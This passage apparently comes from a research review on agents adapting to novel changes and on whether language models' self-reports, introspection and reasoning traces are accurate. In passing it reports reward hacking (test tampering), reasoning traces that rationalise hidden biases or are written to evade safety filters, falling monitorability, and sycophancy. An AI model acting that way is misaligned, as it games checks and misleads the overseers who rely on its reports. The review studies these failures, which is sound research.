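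Success in the window also doesn't show that a repair will last. The researchers define the window for a sudden change from one stable state to another, after which all data are alike. If the change is gradual or temporary, the repair that tests best may suit conditions that have already passed. If every candidate is poor, testing can't identify the missing cause and can only select the least bad candidate or keep the old model.

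### Self-healing since 2024

Later work has extended the idea to language-model agents and to the data systems around a model. *VIGIL* (Cruz, 2025) describes a program that supervises another agent and repairs it in a fixed order of stages. An attempt to skip a stage produces an error, so the language model can't depart from this order. When VIGIL's own diagnostic tool failed because of mismatched data formats, the program reported the exact error, used a backup diagnosis and wrote a repair plan. Such a software error is far easier to diagnose than a change in patients, because the error message often identifies the cause.

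Other researchers use language models mainly to inform people. *Feature Engineering for Agents* (2025) uses them to turn monitoring data into readable reports. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, finds that practitioners see identifying root causes as a major challenge, and suggests that plain-language explanations could help engineers with no training in machine learning.

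*Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) describes a system that combines automatic diagnosis with prepared repairs and human approval. In one worked example, a data column has been renamed. The system compares the table with the last one that worked, finds a similar incident from four months earlier and drafts the correction. In another, a model that predicts which customers will leave has become less accurate. The system proposes retraining, but an engineer has to review the evidence before it starts, and a person decides whether the new model replaces the old one. If no prepared repair applies, or if a repair fails its check, the system hands its findings to the engineer on call. This handoff covers causes that aren't on the system's list, as "cannot determine" does in a causal system map.

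## Whether identifying a novelty helps a system adapt to it

Holder and colleagues found that characterising novelties did not significantly improve adaptation in SAIL-ON. This casts some doubt on the third premise of the case for self-explanation, that describing a novelty helps a system make the right change. A system that has to repair itself may not need a good description of the fault, even though an engineer on call could use one.

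### How SAIL-ON measured adaptation

Each trial was a series of instances, such as games of Monopoly. The first instances were ordinary, and then the evaluators introduced a novelty at a point hidden from the agent and kept it until the end of the trial. A baseline agent, a strong conventional system with no means of handling novelty, went through the same series. The evaluators repeated the trials many times, introducing the novelty at different points.

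A trial counted as correctly detected only if the agent's first alarm came after the novelty arrived. Two other measures compared task performance, whatever the agent had reported. *Novelty reaction performance* (NRP) and *performance task improvement* (PTI) are

NRP = P(agent, after) / P(baseline, before)

PTI = P(agent, after) / [P(agent, after) + P(baseline, after)]

where P is performance on the task before or after the novelty. Suppose the baseline wins 80% of its games before a novelty and 40% after it, while the agent under test wins 60% after it. The agent's NRP is 60/80 = 0.75, so it has kept three quarters of the baseline's original performance. Its PTI is 60/(60 + 40) = 0.6, where 0.5 would mean no advantage over the baseline. The evaluators also calculated both measures for the first tenth of the instances after the novelty, to see how quickly an agent coped.

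An agent that won 60% of its games both before and after the novelty would get the same scores without adapting. SAIL-ON's organisers call such an agent "robust".

Holder and colleagues also report that performance after a novelty did not directly depend on detecting it accurately. They conclude that an agent has to balance the resources it uses to detect novelties against those it uses to cope with them.

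Holder and colleagues give no figures for either lesson and say a complete review of the results is beyond their article's scope. Several teams have published results for their own agents, and the programme has a public repository. But Holder and colleagues do not compare an agent's performance with and without its characterisations, or after correct and incorrect ones. If the agents often characterised novelties wrongly, the lesson would show little about the value of a correct description. They acknowledge that keeping the novelties hidden also makes it hard for reviewers to verify results.

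### Adapting without an explanation

*Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties*, by Holder, Eaves and colleagues, helps to explain the lesson about detection. It uses SAIL-ON's measures to evaluate OTACON, a system that uses motion, door, light and temperature sensors to recognise which of 11 activities, such as cooking or sleeping, a resident is doing. The test data were modelled on recordings from four real homes. Each trial covered 200 days, with a novelty arriving between days 30 and 50, and there were 90 trials for each of SAIL-ON's eight types of novelty.

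OTACON calculates how improbable each new reading is under a model of the old data and looks for a lasting change in that improbability. It then estimates when the home changed, but not how, replaces the old training data with data from after that point, and retrains its classifier. The table shows six of the eight changes.

| Change in the home | Trials correctly detected | NRP, first 20 days | NRP, whole period |
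|---|---|---|---|
| Extra sensors switched on | 17% | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| Sensors in one room switched off | 17% | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Daily activities speeded up | 22% | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| Data from a different resident | 90% | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Resident pretends to go out | 87% | 0.91 | 1.11 |
| Visitors in the home | 91% | 0.81 | 0.92 |

OTACON rarely detected the first three changes, but they hardly affected its performance. It usually detected visitors within a day, but still performed worse with them. Changes that damage performance are easier to detect, so across a mixed set of novelties, good detection can accompany poor performance even if detecting each harmful change helps. A comparison across all of SAIL-ON's novelties could have the same problem.

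The researchers also tested a system that retrained its classifier after every day, whether or not anything had changed. It did not try to detect or describe novelties, yet it adapted about as well as OTACON. The comparison slightly favoured this system because it received some correct labels from the start, while OTACON received them only after reporting a novelty. Even so, a system can adapt well without an explanation if it has enough labelled data and time.

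Retraining has limits when the resident has visitors. If several people set off the same sensors, the classifier has to work out which of them is the resident as well as what the resident is doing. The researchers suggest that OTACON could propose a new hidden variable when its adaptation stalls. This variable would be a hypothesis about what has changed, though the system might not be able to put it into words.

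A test can also prevent agents from succeeding through robustness alone by ensuring that the old solution never works. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) does this with 40 kinds of altered task in Angry Birds. Its example of the idea is a bowling lane that becomes slippery, so that every ball has to cross the changed surface. Detecting the novelty is then trivial, because the agent only has to notice that its usual solution has stopped working. Finding a new solution is still difficult, and human players were much better at it than the 11 agents tested.

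### Breaking one assumption of a successful plan

The smart-home system had months to retrain, but an agent with a single task has to find out what is wrong while it works. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, using terminal agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. Their method, Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection (AGNI), starts from a successful solution and breaks one of the assumptions behind it.

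Suppose an agent completes a task by saving a file in a certain folder. The agent relies on having permission to write there, which the instructions don't mention. AGNI can make the folder read-only without changing the instructions or the test of success. The agent's original commands will then fail, but it can still complete the task by restoring that permission.

To find such assumptions, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 attempts each task eight times, and a separate call to the model analyses the attempts. Other calls propose a change, build it and write an adapted solution. AGNI keeps the changed task only if the adapted solution succeeds, the original solution fails, and GPT-5.5 succeeds in at least one of eight new attempts. A further check rejects the task if any successful attempt shows no sign of adaptation, or if any attempt involves reward hacking, such as tampering with the test or skipping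 required work.

Singh and colleagues evaluated seven models on tasks from three collections. Average success fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on the first collection, from 63.6% to 37.6% on the second, and from 56.2% to 39.8% on the third. The table shows the results for the first collection.

| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% |
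| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% |

GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks but almost 13 percentage points worse on the changed ones, so skill at a task doesn't fully predict how well a model adapts when the task changes. The changes came from GPT-5.5's solutions, but other models nearly always encountered them too. The choice of tasks may favour GPT-5.5, because it had solved every changed task at least once.

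### Telling the agent what has changed

To find out how much a correct description would help, Singh and colleagues added the exact change to the instructions but gave no advice on how to respond. They measured the share of the lost performance that this recovered:

recovery = (P_disclosed − P_changed) / (P_original − P_changed)

If a model's success rate falls from 90% to 60% and the description raises it to 81%, the model has recovered 21 of the 30 lost percentage points, or 70%. The actual average recovery was 71.7%, and individual models ranged from 59.2% to 82.1%. This is good evidence for the third premise, since the agents received the same tasks and no suggested repair. Because recovery was incomplete, the results also show that an agent can be told what has changed and still fail to adapt.

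However, the experiment had no condition in which the agents learned only that something had changed. A general warning might have led them to check their assumptions and find the problem themselves, in which case part of the benefit would come from just knowing that a change had occurred. The agents also received the description before their first command, so they could plan around the change from the start. An agent that diagnoses the change itself usually does so after its first plan has failed.

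The agents' behaviour without the description suggests that detecting a novelty was often not enough for them to adapt to it. A judge based on GPT-5.5 read each attempt and recorded whether the agent recognised the novelty, diagnosed its cause and revised its strategy.

| Stage reached | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the novelty | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed it | 78.5% | 55.3% |
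| Revised the strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised novelties equally often. Assuming each attempt passes through the stages in order, GPT-5.5 diagnosed about 97% of the cases it recognised, compared with 69% for Grok-4.20. Models that adapted poorly were more likely to repeat an approach that had already failed.

A stronger model may be better at both diagnosis and repair, so these figures do not prove that diagnosis caused the better results. GPT-5.5 also judged its own attempts, which could have biased the comparison. But together with the disclosure experiment, the figures suggest that many agents fail because they do not work out what an unexpected result means.

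More reasoning between commands helped some models succeed on changed tasks. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate rose from 41.5% with low reasoning effort to 61.9% with high effort. Kimi-2.6's rate was highest with medium effort, at 74.7%, and fell to 70.8% with high effort.

### What training improved

Singh and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small openly available model. The table compares training on ordinary tasks with training on sets in which half the tasks contained a novelty.

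| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| Ordinary tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| Ordinary tasks and changed versions of other tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% |
| Ordinary and changed versions of the same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| The same, with each step labelled by purpose | 64.3% | 37.9% |

Training on ordinary tasks mostly improved performance on those tasks, and the gap between ordinary and changed tasks grew from 29 to 46 points. Practice with novelties more than doubled success on new changed tasks, even though the model was rewarded only for completing the task, not for giving a correct explanation.

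In the last row, the model labelled each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. These labels describe the purpose of a step, not what has changed in the environment. They could help by prompting the model to investigate instead of repeating a command. But rewarding particular patterns of labels added little. Two such schemes raised success on changed tasks by less than one point, and a third, called Diagnosed Exploration, reduced it to 25.1%. These results suggest that models learn to label a step as a diagnosis more easily than they learn to make a useful diagnosis.

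Another training method, ECHO, raised success on changed tasks to 26.3% with training on ordinary tasks alone. Better general training can therefore help nearly as much as practice with novelties, though the gap between original and changed tasks remained large. The researchers trained only small models and tested them on single, deliberately chosen changes, so larger models or several simultaneous changes might give different results.

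### Learning a rule that changes without notice

A changed folder permission often produces an error message, which gives the agent a clue. A change in how the environment rewards actions may show up only as worse results. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can discover such a change for themselves.

Suppose an agent chooses one of four levels of maintenance for a machine. A hidden rule determines the best level from a few readings, including temperature and vibration, and high vibration calls for more maintenance. Partway through, the rule starts using pressure instead of temperature, and high vibration now calls for less maintenance. Each episode in the benchmark contains a change like this, where one factor replaces another in the rule and a third reverses its effect. The agent is not told about the change.

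The agent can investigate by inventing cases and seeing how well each of the four actions would do. It then makes decisions on batches of real cases and receives a score. A calibrated accuracy of 0% corresponds to random choices and 100% to the best possible ones. The researchers also ask the agent to describe the rule just before the change and again at the end, and compare the two descriptions to measure how much of the change it recognised.

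Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most accurate of the eight models, at 67.3%, followed by GPT-6 Sol at 61.9%. The four most accurate models ranked in the same order on change recognition, where Gemini scored 63.7% and GPT-6 Sol 47.6%. The two scores were less closely related among the less accurate models. GPT-6 Luna was almost as accurate as Qwen3.8-27B (35.1% against 37.7%) but recognised much less of what had changed (10.0% against 25.9%).

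The six models that had learned something about the first rule lost an average of 26.9 points of accuracy in the first batch after the change. In the last two batches, they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level. In 36.3% of the episodes that allowed the comparison, an agent reported exactly the same rule before and after the change. The models were better at noticing a new factor than at noticing that a familiar factor's effect had reversed.

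When Wang and colleagues removed the rule change, accuracy rose by an average of 6.2 points. It rose by an average of 9.4 points when they kept the change but let agents consult their earlier decisions and the results. Requiring agents to test more invented cases increased the number of tests by more than half but lowered accuracy by 2 points. The researchers suggest that agents choose uninformative cases, though they did not measure how informative the cases were.

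These results are less direct evidence than AGNI's that understanding a change helps an agent adapt, because Wang and colleagues never gave the agents a correct description of the new rule. Qwen3.8-27B did worse when its earlier results stayed visible, and it ran far fewer tests of its own. The researchers think it may have trusted evidence that the rule change had made obsolete. An explanation that was true at the start can also mislead an agent that never checks it again.

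### Useful information that agents do not use

An agent may also have the information it needs and carry on as before. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, placed complete solutions inside the environments of three benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps, the documentation listed a command that returned the solution.

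| Benchmark | Attempts in which agents saw the solution | Attempts in which they used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6.3% |

"Used" here includes merely opening the file. The ranges cover three models from 2025, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, so newer agents might behave differently.

The planted solutions show that an agent can see relevant information without acting on it. They are not novelties that break an assumption, though, since an agent that ignores them can still complete the task in the usual way. Prompting gpt-oss-120b to investigate every file it found raised its success on the unmodified Terminal-Bench from 40.0% to 44.5%, so the habit of investigating probably matters beyond this artificial test.

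The agents may not have used some of the solutions because doing so looked like cheating. Engländer and colleagues considered a related possibility, that agents suspected a trap. They had another language model classify an agent's reasoning after it saw a solution but did not use it, and the classifier found no cases of suspicion. An explicit preference for solving the task independently was also rare, at no more than 4.9% for either model on any benchmark.

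The classification had no separate category for concern about cheating, which could have been counted as a preference for independent work. In 44.6% of the Terminal-Bench cases involving gpt-oss-120b, the reasoning mentioned the solution but did not plan to investigate it. The classification cannot show why, and a model may not write down its reason for avoiding something, whether that is concern about cheating or something else.

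Other results suggest that inattention was at least part of the cause. Naming the file README.md, which should look less like forbidden help, barely changed its use on Terminal-Bench (37.5% compared with 37.1%). Asking gpt-oss-120b, when it first saw the solution, to consider whether anything it had observed might be relevant increased use to 53.3%. More reasoning also increased use on Terminal-Bench, from 11% to 37%.

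Reluctance to cheat is a more plausible explanation in AppWorld, where it was obvious that the command gave the answer and more reasoning made almost no difference. When the researchers told gpt-oss-120b to run the solution file on Terminal-Bench, it did so in 95% of attempts, but this instruction both drew attention to the file and gave permission to use it. A fairer test of whether agents use unexpected information would be to plant something clearly legitimate, such as a note that a program has moved to another folder.

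### When a correct description should help

SAIL-ON's lesson and AGNI's disclosure result may concern different situations and different kinds of description, which could explain why they seem to conflict. None of these studies tested this interpretation directly.

AGNI kept only changes that made the original solution fail, so agents needed a new strategy, and information about the change could help them find it. SAIL-ON also included changes that some agents could ignore. If switching off the sensors in one room hardly affects a smart home's accuracy, the system gains little from even a perfect description of the change. Coltrane likewise did not win Monopoly games more often after it correctly described how two properties had swapped places.

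The descriptions also differed in detail. "You cannot write to this folder" rules out a particular plan and suggests what to try next. A SAIL-ON category such as "relations" is much less useful for choosing an action, and an agent might have adapted first and selected the category afterwards for the evaluators. But a repair by HYDRA can directly improve the next plan.

If this interpretation is right, describing a novelty helps most when the old strategy fails, the right new strategy depends on what has changed, and the system has too little time or data to find it by practice. A system with a robust strategy may not need to detect or describe the novelty, and one that can retrain every day may need only fresh labels.

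A direct test would tell some agents only that something has changed, others what category of change it is, and others exactly what changed. It would include both tasks that require a new strategy and tasks that do not. Knowing the exact change should help most on tasks that require a new strategy, while none of the three kinds of information should help much on the other tasks. If the general warning worked as well as the exact change, the benefit would come from detecting the novelty, and the third premise would lose most of its support.

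One difficulty for this interpretation is that SAIL-ON's agents faced eight types of novelty, and at least some presumably required new strategies, which better characterisation might have been expected to help with. Without separate results for each type of novelty and for correct and incorrect characterisations, it is impossible to tell whether the descriptions were unnecessary, too general or wrong.

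AGNI's disclosure result also has limited implications for self-explanation, because a model's own diagnosis can be wrong. The researchers knew that the disclosed information was correct because they had made the change themselves. Suppose an agent succeeds in 50% of tasks without a diagnosis, 70% with a correct one and 30% with a wrong one. If 80% of its diagnoses are correct, it will succeed in 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62% of tasks. If only half are correct, the diagnoses will bring no benefit on average, and if fewer are correct, they will lower the success rate.

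A correct diagnosis helps only if it influences what the system does, and the actions of some driving models barely depend on the reasoning they write. Engländer and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in gpt-oss-120b. The model succeeded in 44.5% of attempts on Terminal-Bench without help, in 76.3% when the user's instructions included the complete solution, and in only 61.7% when the solution was inserted into the model's own first thought.

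## Whether a model's account of its own difficulty is true

A wrong diagnosis can leave an agent worse off than no diagnosis, so it matters whether anyone can check what a model reports. Suppose a self-driving car stops and gives two messages: "This scene contains an overturned lorry" and "I am unsure because I have not seen this before." A passenger can check the first message by looking out of the window, but not the second, because it is about the model.

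The second message contains three claims: the model is unsure, its training data contained nothing like this scene, and the gap in the data caused the uncertainty. An engineer can test the first claim by running the model several times to see whether its answers vary. Testing the second requires searching the training data and deciding what counts as "like this". The lack of an exact match is too common to explain much. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) found that 44% of the five-word sequences in one set of ordinary questions appeared nowhere in a training corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

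The claim about the cause is the hardest to test, and it can be false when the other two are true. The car may be uncertain and may never have encountered an overturned lorry, but the cause of its difficulty may be low sun shining into the camera. In that case, training it on more pictures of lorries would not fix the problem.

### Rival definitions of introspection

Researchers usually discuss such statements as introspection, but they disagree about what counts as success. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a "lightweight" definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report.

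One of Comșa and Shanahan's examples fails this test. They asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model cannot do. They conclude that the model was most likely imitating the way human writers describe their work.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think the lightweight definition counts too much as introspection. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can then report a fever accurately, and the fever caused the reading, but nobody would call this introspection. They define introspection as a process that is more reliable than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. This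 requires privileged access, the ability to report on one's own states better than an outside observer could with the same evidence.

Lindsey (2026) sets four conditions for introspective awareness in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. A model's report must be accurate and causally depend on the state it describes. That influence must run inside the model, not through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the state as its own before reporting it. A model driven to say "love" when asked for its thoughts, without first representing the state that way, would not qualify.

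Suppose the car's model writes three conflicting descriptions of the scene, reads them back and reports that it is unsure. Comșa and Shanahan could accept this as introspection because the model's uncertainty caused the conflicting descriptions, which led to the report. Song and colleagues would reject it because a passenger who read the same descriptions could also conclude that the model was unsure, and Lindsey would reject it because the uncertainty influenced the report through the model's own output.

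The case for self-explanation requires something close to the lightweight definition. An engineer can act on a model's report if it is true and depends on what it describes, even if an outsider could have worked out the same thing. Privileged access matters when deciding whether to ask the model at all or to rely on an outside analyst.

### Guessing the temperature

Comșa and Shanahan's successful example concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its next word. A word that scores one point higher than another is e^(1/T) times as likely to be picked, where T is the temperature, which is about 7.4 times at T = 0.5 but only about 1.6 times at T = 2. High temperatures therefore produce stranger text, and Gemini sometimes inferred its temperature correctly from what it had written.

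Song and colleagues repeated the exercise with two GPT-4 models and two Gemini models at temperatures from 0 to 2. They asked for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a computer game). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after being asked for a crazy sentence and a low one after being asked for a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting.

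In a second study, each model judged the temperature at which sentences had been generated, some by itself and some by the other three models. It was no more accurate about its own sentences than about theirs, and no better than guessing on either.

This is good evidence against taking a correct temperature report at face value, but weaker evidence about introspection in general. Temperature acts only at the final step, when the system turns the model's scores into a choice of word. It affects the network's activity only through the words already chosen, so a model could have hardly any privileged access to it. Uncertainty about an unfamiliar scene could be different, because it may arise in the network itself.

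### Inserting a concept into a model's activity

Lindsey tested a model's access to its own internal states by inserting states into the network. To get a pattern representing capital letters, he recorded the activity of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on a prompt written in capitals and subtracted its activity on a control prompt. He told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into it, added the pattern in only some trials, and asked what it noticed.

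In one trial, the model immediately reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. It had not yet written anything from which it could have inferred the injection, so the detection must have been internal. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the right network layer and injection strength. The other models he tested did so less often or not at all.

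Another experiment tested a model's statements about its own intentions. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's answer where it made no sense, and the model then described the word as an accident. When he also added the pattern for bread to the model's earlier activity, it accepted the word as intended. The model's account of its intention therefore depended on an internal state, as a grounded report should. But Lindsey had planted that state, so a report can accurately reflect a model's activity and still mislead someone about where that activity came from.

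Lindsey stresses that the models still usually fail, and that they may invent the details they add to a correct detection. The trials also asked the models only whether a thought had been injected, so the results don't establish what the models were detecting. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, which makes the model's state unusual without anyone directly altering its activity.

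Two openly available models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, reproduced Lindsey's basic result. They often reported an injection when there was one and rarely did in ordinary trials. However, they also reported injections in the trials with the manipulated prompt. When given "the prompt was manipulated" as a third possible answer, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

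In these results, the models seem to register that something is odd, but they cannot reliably distinguish two causes of the oddness. This is consistent with *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), which reports that the components that detect anomalies also help a model report other internal signals. Such a mechanism could support the car's claim that it is unsure, but not its claim about why.

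Singh and colleagues could not run their test on the Claude models, and they don't conclude that models lack introspection. They concede that a model could correctly monitor the content of a state without knowing its origin. But when a model explains a difficulty, an engineer needs to know where the state came from.

### When the input gives the answer away

Singh and colleagues found a simpler problem in experiments where models predict labels that researchers computed from the models' own activity. In one experiment, the label indicates whether a model leans towards a fact it has learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France, or towards a false claim in the prompt that the capital is Rome. Correct predictions seemed to show that the model could monitor its own beliefs.

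Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on representations of the names, taken before the network had processed them in context. For the learned fact, the classifier predicted the labels with 50% accuracy for Llama-3-70B and 57% for Gemma-3-27B, compared with 46% and 48% for the models themselves. The researchers suggest that the classifier used simple properties of the names, such as how common they are.

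A model could use the same shortcut when it reports that an input is unfamiliar. It could call a name unfamiliar because the name looks rare, and it would often be right without using any information about what it has learned. A passenger could likewise guess that an overturned lorry is unfamiliar because it is a rare sight.

### Training models to explain their own computations

Training might help models give better reports. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) start with an existing interpretability method that describes what activates a feature inside a model. If a feature responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the description might be "city names". They then insert the feature into an explainer model as if it were a word and train the explainer to produce the description.

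The researchers gave the same task to a copy of the target model, Llama-3.1-8B, and to other explainers. When another model's internal representations differed in size from the target's, training also had to find a translation between the two. Both scores in the table are out of 100. The first is a language model's rating of how well descriptions of new features matched the reference descriptions. The second measures how well a description predicts when a pattern of the target's full activity will occur.

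| Explainer | New features | Full activity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (same as target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, translation trained first | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without explanation training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

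The much larger 70B model explained the target less well than the target's own copy did. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. They found the same pattern when explainers predicted how the target's output would change after someone altered its internal activity or removed part of its input. Self-explanation also matched the method that copies the most similar description, while using only 0.8% as many training examples.

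Singh and colleagues attribute the advantage to architecture, because a model processes its own representations in the form it produced them, while a different model first has to learn to translate them. The table supports this explanation. Training the translation beforehand raised the 70B model's score on full activity from 12.6 to 33.8, and Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the target, did about as well as the target.

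By the standard of Song and colleagues, that last result seems decisive, because Llama-3-8B is a third party of the same size and was equally reliable. The access belongs to a family of similar models, not to the individual model. I don't think this makes the method less useful, because an engineer who wants a true description can use any convenient model from that family. But in the experiment, researchers selected the patterns and gave them to the explainer, whereas the car would have to find the pattern responsible for its uncertainty before describing it.

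### How accurate self-reports can emerge

A model's reasons for choosing are closer to what the car would have to report. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained models to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters, using a design from earlier work by Plunkett and others. Gregor Samsa, for instance, chooses between washing machines that differ in five attributes, including noise and price. Each character has a hidden, randomly chosen weight for each attribute and prefers the option with the higher weighted total.

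The training data contain only choices, not the weights. After training, the researchers estimate the weights from the model's choices and, in a separate conversation, ask the model to state them. They measure faithfulness as the correlation between the estimated and stated weights. Because the weights are random, the model can't succeed by guessing what people usually want from a washing machine.

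After 1,000 training steps, Qwen3-32B already chose well. The weights behind its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden weights, but its reports had a faithfulness of only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the correlation had risen to 0.92 and faithfulness to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

The early version resembles the hotel robot that gave a false reason for ignoring a man. If a model weighs noise most heavily but reports that price matters most, its report will still fit its choices whenever the quieter machine is also cheaper. Good performance therefore doesn't show that a model's stated reasons are true. Smaller models also learned to choose well, but their reports did not recover in the same way, and the 4B and 8B models' reports became negatively correlated with their choices.

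Atkinson and colleagues then looked for the difference inside the network and found that the learned preferences in the later version of the 32B model depended on layers five or six places earlier than in the early version. The researchers suggest that the model's existing machinery for putting things into words can use information only if it appears early enough in the network. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers of Qwen3-14B, which forced the preferences into early layers. Its reports became markedly more accurate than when they trained every layer.

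The researchers also developed a test that does not involve reading the reports. For 32 pairs of models, one faithful and one unfaithful, they scored how much each trained component contributed to choosing and how much it contributed to reporting. The similarity between the two sets of scores, where 1 would mean the same pattern, averaged 0.34 for faithful models and 0.08 for unfaithful ones. When the researchers activated only the components that mattered most for one task, faithful models recovered a given share of their behaviour on the other task with 8 to 12 times fewer components.

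The two groups overlap, so a low score does not show that an individual model's report is false. A model could even report accurately through a separate mechanism, and its reports would then become inaccurate if only its behaviour changed. The preferences are also stable traits that the model learned over thousands of examples, whereas a model has had no such practice with an unfamiliar scene.

Self-descriptions of broader traits can be much less accurate. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' accounts of themselves with measurements of behaviour such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Models' self-reports in answer to abstract questions averaged a score of 0.04, compared with 0.16 for a generic report and 0.30 for an outside analyst's forecast. Giving a model its own measured history raised its score to 0.19, but an analyst with the same history scored 0.28.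 This suggests that an outside analyst is usually a better source on a model's behaviour than the model itself.

### Whether reasoning traces are faithful

Many language models write a reasoning trace before they answer. The trace is text that the model has learned to produce, and it may not record how the model reached the answer. For example, a driving model might write "unfamiliar obstacle, so slow down" and then slow down for a different reason.

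*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early experiment by Turpin and colleagues, who biased models towards particular answers. The models generally justified those answers with plausible arguments and did not mention the bias. Barez, Wu and colleagues list similar failures in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). A model may invent a derivation for an answer it has memorised. Rewards for helpful responses can encourage convincing explanations whether or not they are accurate, and a model may learn to write reasoning that avoids triggering safety filters.

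An engineer can check a trace directly by changing something it cites or leaves out and running the model again. For example, a question might include the hint "B", and the model might answer B after a long argument about history that never mentions the hint. If deleting the hint changes the answer, the trace omitted a cause. Li and colleagues use the same kind of test to produce training examples for their third task, in which explainers predict the effect of removing part of the input.

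Traces are sometimes faithful. Barez and colleagues cite work from 2026 suggesting that explanations may be more faithful when a task requires reasoning. In a single run, Atkinson and colleagues let their 32B model reason before answering, and its reports were fairly accurate even in the early period, when the reports it gave without reasoning were poor. Reasoning may let a model work through a choice and observe what it favours. Under the lightweight definition, that would be a legitimate way to reach a true report.

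A model can also fail to act on what is in its trace, as Engländer and colleagues found with gpt-oss-120b. Driving models sometimes state one manoeuvre and execute another.

OpenAI stated in September 2026 that monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra. Monitorability is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from evidence such as reasoning traces. It differs from faithfulness, since a short trace could be entirely true and still omit what a monitor needs. Even so, a decrease weakens the hope that more capable models will automatically give better accounts of themselves.

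### Using measurements and reports to check each other

Engineers can test a report against measurements of the model's internals. If the car's model attributes its uncertainty to darkness, an engineer can look for a feature that responds to dark images and suppress it. If the report is true, the uncertainty should fall. If the uncertainty stays the same and falls only when the engineer suppresses a feature for unusual vehicles, the report was probably false. Barez and colleagues recommend such interventions. They also recommend checking that rewording the question doesn't change the answer and that the model's confidence in an explanation matches the explanation's accuracy.

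A model's report of its difficulty can also help an engineer choose what to measure. The feature set that Li and colleagues used for Llama-3.1-8B has about 131,000 features for each layer, too many to test one by one each time the model has difficulty. An engineer can get a report by asking one question and, if it mentions darkness, start with the features related to darkness.

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) gives examples of self-reports that an auditor could use as leads. A model trained on false trivia might give a narrow report that repeats the data, such as a claim that the moon is made of cheese, or a broad report that it tends to say things that are not true. The broad report is more useful to an auditor, who already has the training data but may not know that the model now makes false claims about other subjects. The auditor can then ask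 the model about unrelated subjects and count the errors.

Asking a model why it finds a picture difficult works only if the question is open-ended. Barez and colleagues report that models may be biased towards confirming whatever explanation the questioner suggests, so a model could answer yes to "Is it because of the darkness?" for any picture. They also warn that a self-report can't establish that something is absent.

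Measurements can also mislead, including the spread of a model's probabilities over possible next words, which is sometimes used to gauge uncertainty. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that models often fabricate with high confidence and are less certain when they retrieve uncommon knowledge. An engineer who trusted this measure might therefore reject a model's true report of ignorance. Barez and colleagues also describe a study in which tools that read a model's internal activity gave no advantage over transcripts alone for predicting its behaviour in changed circumstances.

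Agreement between a report and a measurement is weaker evidence that the report is true if one was used to produce the other. Li and colleagues train their explainers on descriptions from an automated interpretability method. If that method mislabels a feature for capital cities as one for cities in general, the explainer will learn the error and its reports will agree with the method's descriptions. An intervention is a more independent check because it tests what the model does.

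### A direct test of reported unfamiliarity

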